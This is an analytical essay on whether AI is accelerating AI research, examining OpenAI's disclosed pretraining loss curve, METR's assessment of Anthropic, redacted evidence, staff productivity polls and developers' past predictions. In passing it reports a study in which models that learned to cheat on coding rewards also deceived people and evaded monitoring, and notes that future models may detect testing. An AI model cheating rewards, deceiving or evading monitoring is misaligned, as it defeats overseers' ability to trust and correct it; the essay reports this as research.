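While reasoning models improved, many observers concluded that pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports by Bloomberg and The Information that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were basing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, just as growing evidence suggested that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

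The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed, reporting that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and that it had improved as scaling laws predicted. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic did not sell the model because it was more useful for generating training data and judging a smaller model's answers. The smaller model was also cheaper to run. Understanding AI notes that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for a Sonnet model. The lack of publicly released large models could therefore mean that they had failed or that companies were keeping them for internal use.

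Chips were also in short supply. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations if the jump in size from GPT-4 had matched those between earlier generations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would occupy at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. He thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up around half of them for three months. He also thought it was unrealistic to make models a hundred times larger every two years, because that would require ten times as many chips each year. Researchers at Epoch AI expected OpenAI to resume large-scale pretraining with GPT-6.

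### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki disclosed the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. The company measured these losses on code from its internal codebase that it had held back from training. The table converts the main figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the correct next token, which is e^(−loss).

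| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| A future model | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Transformative, but unknown |

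The rise from 40% to 47% is per token, so it compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the actual text about e^15, or 3.3 million, times more probable. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because DeepMind tested its models on different text.

Pachocki calls the abilities "emergent" because researchers could follow the loss but did not know in advance what a model could do at each level. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, but the important results came only after it switched to the model at 0.76. This is better evidence for his view than the general history of GPT models, because the company posed such problems both before and after the switch. But better reinforcement learning or longer reasoning may also have contributed to the results.

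He forecasts "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68–0.70, but he does not know which abilities will appear and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He also expects such models to be harder to check for misalignment and more likely to notice that someone is testing them. His forecast would be hard to prove wrong because nearly any impressive new ability would count in its favour.

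The post acknowledges four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their losses are hard to compare.
- No particular loss corresponds to success on a task that people care about.
- The loss leaves out progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.
- Nobody knows the floor. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach it, although smaller falls would then represent larger gains in intelligence.

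The last point could make the theory harder to disprove. If the curve flattens in 2027, pretraining may have stopped working, or models may be close to the floor and still improving rapidly. Only testing what the models can do could distinguish these cases.

The third weakness appears in OpenAI's own data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. Anyone who had followed only this measure until the end of 2025 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

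Pachocki expects AI to change pretraining. He says it is conceivable that, as soon as 2027, AI will produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining like the one OpenAI saw in mathematics. He thinks the cases are similar because deep learning researchers have a long history of missing simple ideas for years, and because OpenAI has already seen how suddenly a model can become useful to specialists. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A model can check a proof in minutes, whereas testing an idea about pretraining may require a training run. He thinks AI will also help with alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pretraining as much as possible.

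### METR's estimate of the speed-up

OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. They left an unreleased internal OpenAI model out of the fit. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

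Counting from November 2026, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's next window in the spring of 2027 at the new rate and in the summer of 2029 at the old one. The loss has to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, which would take under five months at the new rate of 0.156 a year and about 2.7 years at the old rate of 0.022 a year. Reaching 0.68 would take just over six months at the new rate and 3.6 years at the old one. OpenAI may already be closer than this, because the chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, its best named model.

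The old rate is an average of two different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Even if GPT-3.5 dates from the start of 2022, the loss fell by about 0.07 a year, three times METR's average for the period. The loss then stayed almost flat until early 2026, apart from GPT-4.5. OpenAI's curve therefore looks more like two steep falls with a long pause between them than a slow trend that suddenly became fast.

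Loss falling seven times as fast as before does not mean that capability is rising seven times as fast. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Loss was falling quickly in those same months. The gains were large in mathematics but apparently smaller in everyday research work. There may also be a delay between training a better model and learning how to use it well.

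### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its held-out test set is small. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o and may not have corrected its published losses for the change. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.90 per new token would then equal 0.81 per old token. In that case, OpenAI's models would have improved during the flat period, and the contrast with 2026 would be smaller. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began two years later.

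Testing on code could also distort the result. A company that adds more code to its training data will get a lower loss on code even if its model doesn't improve at anything else. Raschka mentions the right share of code as one of the questions that pretraining researchers work on, and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to improve its coding models. The results in mathematics make it unlikely that the models only got better at predicting code. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing losses for the same models on several kinds of text, measured per character instead of per token.

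The best explanation for the timing is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed pretraining. gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong, and faults METR's analysis for omitting it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it had both unused ideas and unused computing power. gw estimates that about five or six months separated Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for another full training run, since outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months.

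GPT-4.5 fits this account. Karpathy estimated in February 2025 that each 0.5 increase in OpenAI's version numbers meant about ten times more pretraining compute. Extrapolating from GPT-4 with Chinchilla's constants gives GPT-4.5 a predicted loss of 0.85 or lower, even with the floor as high as 0.70. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a 2026 column by 极客慢生活 on the Chinese site Sina Finance, reports an actual loss of 0.876. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that something held back OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and that the company later fixed it.

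Scaling laws also roughly indicate whether ordinary progress could produce such a large fall. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the computing power closed 29% of the gap between the loss and its floor. The table applies that figure to OpenAI's losses for three possible floors. "Effective computing power" counts a better training method as if it were extra chips. DeepMind did not fit its constants to OpenAI's code, so only the rough size of the numbers is meaningful.

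| Assumed floor | Effective computing power needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | To go from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time for the second step at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 times as much | 2.5 times as much | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 21 times as much | 6 times as much | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 82 times as much | 23 times as much | 16 months |

The *International AI Safety Report* implies combined growth of at least tenfold a year, with computing power for the largest runs growing fivefold and efficiency at least doubling. At tenfold a year, growth from GPT-4 in March 2023 to February 2026 would have been about 800-fold. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 requires far less in every row. OpenAI could therefore have achieved the whole fall by belatedly using ordinary improvements in chips and methods, with no help from AI.

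If that is what happened, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. It would still fall much faster than at METR's old rate, reaching 0.70 in five to 16 months instead of 2.7 years. The slowdown may not come soon, because OpenAI may have used only a small part of the backlog so far. How much it can use depends on how much the resulting larger models cost to run.

OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only "in a smaller part" to automation, though it says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki's modest estimate of AI's role is more believable because he was arguing for limits on AI development, and a larger role would have strengthened his case.

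The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up on benchmarks to AI and rules out extra computing power as the cause. But Anthropic had earlier said that the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview came from human research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying it interviewed the people involved to confirm this but could not publish the details. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had also enlarged or improved pretraining for that model.

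Anthropic's speed-up may be a case of catching up with OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of each company's benchmark trend roughly doubled once, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, in which case AI assistance would explain less of the change.

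More data could separate these explanations. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computing power used in training instead of the date. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, their lower losses came from more computing power. If they lie below it, OpenAI found better methods, and it would need to disclose how much of that work AI did to show whether AI was responsible. The next few models will also help, because the fall in loss should eventually slow if it comes from catching up, but continue or steepen if it comes from growing help from AI.

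### Anthropic's curve and the limits of loss

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts the two companies' losses side by side, and both fall over time. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The curves can't show which company has the better pretrained models, because of the differences in data that Pachocki listed. But they make it less likely that OpenAI's falling loss comes from a peculiarity of its codebase.

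Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has three drawbacks as the basis for such a limit. The main one in 极客慢生活's account of his reply is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model.

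The column illustrates this with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly rose from 130 to 140 at nearly the same loss. Pretraining still mattered, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither was a reasoning model.

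极客慢生活 adds that a limit on loss alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers. A model may learn to get its reward by cheating. In an Anthropic study from November 2025, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also deceived people and evaded monitoring in situations they had not been trained on.

A company could also raise its measured loss on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a limit on loss worthwhile but weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could game it. They point out that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z. If one token in a thousand contained a Z, and a developer trained its model to give those tokens a probability of e^(−100), the average loss would rise by about 100/1,000, or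 0.1. That would cancel two-thirds of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, yet the model would be almost as useful as before. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such reason to inflate the losses they published in 2026, but a binding limit would give them one, making later loss curves less reliable evidence of how fast their models were improving.

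## How far AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies

The best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason. But Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence before publication. OpenAI credits AI with only a smaller part of its own recent gains in pretraining, and other measures of AI's contribution range from modest to twelvefold.

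### From research tasks to better models

The acceleration that developers expect requires four things to happen in turn:

1. AI completes tasks that researchers would otherwise do, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. Researchers therefore get more done.
3. Their extra work produces better training methods sooner.
4. Models trained with those methods are more capable, including at AI research, and the cycle repeats.

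Gains can shrink at every step. For example, a finished task may be useless. A study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research, examined code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the benchmark's tests.

Researchers also do work that AI barely helps with. Suppose AI makes a share s of a researcher's work k times faster and leaves the rest as it was. If the mix of work stays the same, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

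1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster, the factor is only 1.85, because the other half takes as long as before.

Researchers may shift toward writing more code, though, once it takes less effort. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, but some of his colleagues disagree.

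Kwa assumes that each new line of code is as good and as concise as the old ones. This assumption matters in one standard economic model, where output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding was a third of the job, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. But if AI needs two lines where a person needed one, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises only about 1.6-fold.

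When researchers become more productive, training methods don't improve faster by the same factor, because researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. Progress also depends on more than methods. Suppose half of ordinary progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power. If methods improve twice as fast while computing power grows as before, overall progress speeds up by only 50%. Doubling it would require methods to improve three times as fast. METR had such limits in mind when it wrote that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's report.

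A better training method helps only after the company has trained a model with it, and the new model may improve mainly at tasks that software can grade. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the access it had. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained them, computing budgets, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed subjects, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data that it considered too sensitive.

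METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic's models' scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR writes that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

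The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with that model, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

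The confidence interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies even more when METR changes its method of analysis. METR therefore gives a looser overall judgment. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

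METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the current acceleration. Its researchers estimate that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in research, though they call this number very uncertain. Hiring may also have contributed, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This conflicts only partly with METR's finding, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without making its training runs grow faster, but it is a reason to treat 80% as a rough guess.

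METR's two central figures can be used to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic moves at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, its pace without that help would be about 1.18 times the old one. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18). If AI accounts for only half of the extra speed, the ratio is about 1.3. Neither ratio includes any help that AI was already giving before October 2025.

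Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It does not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon contribute more. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, a lack of chips for training or experiments, or a slowdown in finding better algorithms, and saw no evidence of a serious one. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

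METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or because the models' practical effects have sometimes grown faster than the AECI.

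Most of the METR staff who worked on the project came to think that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though not everyone on the team agreed on how to read the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The majority's conclusion is more persuasive because they changed their minds after seeing internal data. METR's independence also adds credibility, since it takes no payment from the companies for its work, although it relies on them for access to people, data and models.

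### The redactions and McCandlish's reply

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could freely publish its conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on removed material, which they did. Anthropic cut from the report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Xataka, the missing parts include estimates of how much training had sped up, a breakdown of progress by computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks.

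Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% estimate or the finding that no bottleneck is in sight. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. METR itself is more cautious. It says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. After reading the removed pages, METR's staff may be convinced that something changed without knowing precisely how much.

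Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much" (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that the pace could, by default, increase further.

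McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of its pace.

His second reason is plausible for details of training methods, but weaker for a rough estimate of how much progress came from computing power, data and algorithms. That estimate would help outsiders judge METR's without telling a competitor how to copy anything. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. He praises OpenAI for releasing detailed figures on how its researchers use AI, and says Google appears to be following OpenAI's example.

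### Anthropic's public and private estimates

In a Risk Report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

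METR reviewed this report, a private version of it and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Updates* lists the review of the report's section on automated research under 5 November, the same day METR published its main assessment.

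Anthropic's August statement and METR's November figure may both be true, because they measure different things. Anthropic compared its pace of research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace. With METR's central figures, AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is below Anthropic's threshold of two. But METR had seen both versions of the document and thought the public one made the speedup seem too small. A reader who relied only on Anthropic's public statements in August would have underestimated the speedup that the company's own data suggested.

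The distinction also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing risks from its models, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the policy and her colleagues' assessment, wrote that Anthropic appears to have crossed that threshold already. Given the margin of error, an estimate of 1.6 or 1.9 could fall on either side of a twofold threshold, so the company's choice of measure may decide whether it has crossed it.

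### What the companies count

The companies also publish simpler figures on AI's part in their research, and nearly all of them have risen quickly in 2026.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day at Anthropic | 2021–2024 average | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | More code is not proportionally more research |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February | 26%, August | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
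| Acceleration in Anthropic's system cards | At least 1.5 times, Claude Opus 5.5 | About 1.7 times, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Scores mostly reflect tasks that are easy to check |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours | 23%, March | 46%, October | The mix of tasks may have changed |
| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff | 4 times, March | 12 times, October | Employees can't observe how they would have worked without AI |

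The share of research that Claude leads has grown fastest, but it measures who directs the work, not how fast the work goes. People still supervised Claude when it led. If Claude had instantly finished the 26% of research it led while people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast.

Forecasts based on this index also depend heavily on their assumptions. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of the year. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while an S-curve through the same two points gets there early in 2027. Both assume that the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the work Claude already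 leads, which is doubtful if researchers delegated the easiest parts first.

OpenAI's success rate reflects ordinary research more closely because it comes from tasks that its researchers actually gave to agents. But researchers learn which tasks are worth delegating, so the rate could rise even if the models stayed the same. Naam's main objection to the benchmark forecasts is based on the same figures.

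The estimate rose from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, published in September, to 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, published weeks later that autumn. Because the cards came out so close together, the rise probably reflects a revised estimate rather than a further acceleration.

### Staff polls and the 2025 trial

The largest claims about AI's contribution come from users' own estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model in October estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been half that, according to The Indian Express. In a March survey of 130 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, the median estimate was four times. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan wrote that an earlier system card had reported a median of two and a mean above three for heavy users, but doubted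 the numbers.

METR regards the Slack polls as very weak evidence. Infobae reports that employees put little effort into their answers and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. If 30 engineers each write code faster but share one queue for chips, the company may run hardly any more experiments than before.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one sense of a fourfold gain, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to have no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely. Anthropic also thought the real figure for Mythos Preview was somewhat below four.

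Estimates from outside the company are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers whose median answers implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubted that the true gains were so large.

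METR's scepticism about such answers dates from a randomised trial it ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

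The programmers thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. They estimated that a task took 0.80 times as long with AI, but it took 1.19 times as long, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees overestimated their productivity by the same factor, their twelvefold estimate would fall to eightfold, and the fourfold estimate reported in March would fall to 2.7-fold. That error alone wouldn't explain the gap between twelvefold productivity and the 1.6-fold effect on the company's progress calculated above from METR's figures. The rest of the gap would have to come from larger errors, work that adds little to the next model, or limits such as computing power.

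The trial is a poor guide to how useful AI is now, because the programmers used tools from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat it with newer tools. METR estimated that programmers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was only 4% faster.

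These figures probably understated the benefit. Some programmers did not submit tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where it helped most. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR decided to change the experiment's design because of these problems. The follow-up weakens the claim that AI slows experts down, but it does not support claims of large gains, since even an 18% saving in time makes a person only about 1.2 times as fast.

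METR found similar problems in a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that AI's role was still limited and that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR replied that the survey provided little evidence because too few people had taken part, the possible answers were too coarse and the framing was poor. It also said that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative, and that the argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

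METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic's argument had also relied heavily on non-public information. Judging by the two cases together, self-reports are equally unreliable whether they favour caution or alarm. The steady rise in the polls is somewhat more informative than their level, because the same biases probably affected each round. Employees very likely find each new model more helpful than the last, even if they can't say by how much.

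### Short tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's objection starts from the difference between benchmark tasks, which software can mark as right or wrong, and researchers' daily work, which involves unclear goals, unfamiliar code and tools that fail. In September, OpenAI published monthly success rates for real tasks, and it updated them in November. Google published similar data for a single period when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model.

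Naam derived his 80% horizons of under 20 minutes from these data. They are 33 times shorter than the ECI implies at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google. OpenAI's figure already allows for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, overestimates the horizon on real tasks by more than a hundredfold, and he finds the gap is growing. He says little about Anthropic because the company has not released comparable data.

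A gap this large would matter less if real-world horizons grew as fast as benchmark ones. Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold difference is about five, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. The slow growth at OpenAI from June to October is therefore the stronger part of his case. It is only a few months of data from one company, but METR found Anthropic moving at almost twice its old pace in the same period.

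Short horizons at 80% success do not rule out a large speed-up, because an assistant can be useful without being reliable. Take a three-hour task that an agent completes 46% of the time, roughly OpenAI's rate in October. Suppose a researcher needs 20 minutes to give the instructions and check the result, and does the task personally whenever the agent fails. The average time is

20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes,

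so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. If checking takes an hour, the gain falls to about 15%, and above 83 minutes it disappears. Much of AI's value in research thus depends on how quickly people can recognise bad work, which neither a benchmark score nor an 80% horizon measures.

Naam's evidence is strongest against forecasts that AI will soon run long research projects alone. It is much weaker against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is about well-specified tasks and a speed-up that comes mainly from AI assisting people. But it makes a twelvefold gain hard to believe, unless Anthropic's unreleased models are far better at everyday research than OpenAI's and Google's.

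### Whether Anthropic repeated OpenAI's jump

nostalgebraist's objection is that the faster rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores since late 2025 repeats the jump that OpenAI's scores made with reasoning models in 2024. On this view, Anthropic got the same one-time boost a year late, and METR mistook it for the effect of AI on research.

The timing fits this explanation, and METR partly agrees, writing that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. Naam also notes that much of Anthropic's improvement on public benchmarks came from catching up with the leading companies. OpenAI's earlier jump happened when AI could do far less research than it can now, so a company's rate of improvement can evidently double without much help from AI.

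Anthropic may have had another one-time gain from increasing the size of its models. A comment on the article by Forecasting AI Futures suggests that a company that waits to train a much larger model will see a one-time jump in its scores when it does. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview are consistent with this. The model scored about 5.8 AECI points above the older trend of about 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released later, scored almost exactly on the older trend.

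A rise 1.9 times as fast as that trend would add about 12 extra points in a year, so a single jump of 5.8 points would explain nearly half of the acceleration. However, Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence than it looks. It came out so soon after Mythos Preview that AI assistance had little time to affect it, and Anthropic may have trained it partly on the larger model's answers.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of improvement before and after it. But he argues that this reading fails once the unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4 are included, because the scores keep moving further from the old trend. Anthropic had also been selling reasoning models since February 2025, well before the acceleration METR dates to October. If reasoning explains the acceleration, the cause would have to be a later increase in the scale of reinforcement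 learning, which outsiders can't confirm from the published data.

METR's 80% estimate and nostalgebraist's explanation may apply to different months. METR's figure describes the acceleration in October 2026, and METR thinks AI's share grew over the year. Reinforcement learning and a larger model could have produced most of the early gain, and AI assistance most of the later gain as models improved. If so, Anthropic's pace should keep increasing as its models get better at research, whereas after a one-time boost it would hold steady or fall. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is too small to show which is happening, given a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

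OpenAI offers a better test because reasoning models had already sped up its progress in 2024. If the rate of improvement in its internal scores has doubled again, a late switch to reinforcement learning can't be the reason. Checking this would require the kind of access to OpenAI's unreleased models and research records that METR had at Anthropic.

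## How developers' earlier predictions turned out

Outsiders can't inspect most of the companies' internal data, but they can check whether the companies' predictions came true. Executives' predictions that AI would be doing people's work by a given date have mostly come true late or not at all. Outside researchers and professional forecasters have more often underestimated how well AI would do on tests with checkable answers.

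### How to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires its original wording, its date and a criterion for whether it came true. The wording matters because headlines tend to drop words like "may". A claim that something may happen, with no probability attached, can't turn out false, so the table marks such claims as unscorable. Ideally, someone other than the forecaster does the scoring, but a company may be the only one with the data to check claims about its internal systems.

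| Who and when | Prediction | Test of success and judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early in GPT-4's training | GPT-4's final loss | Loss on held-out code; OpenAI | Accurate |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | AI beats everyone at nearly all mental work by April 2026; no agreed judge | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | None for "may" or "materially" | Unscorable |
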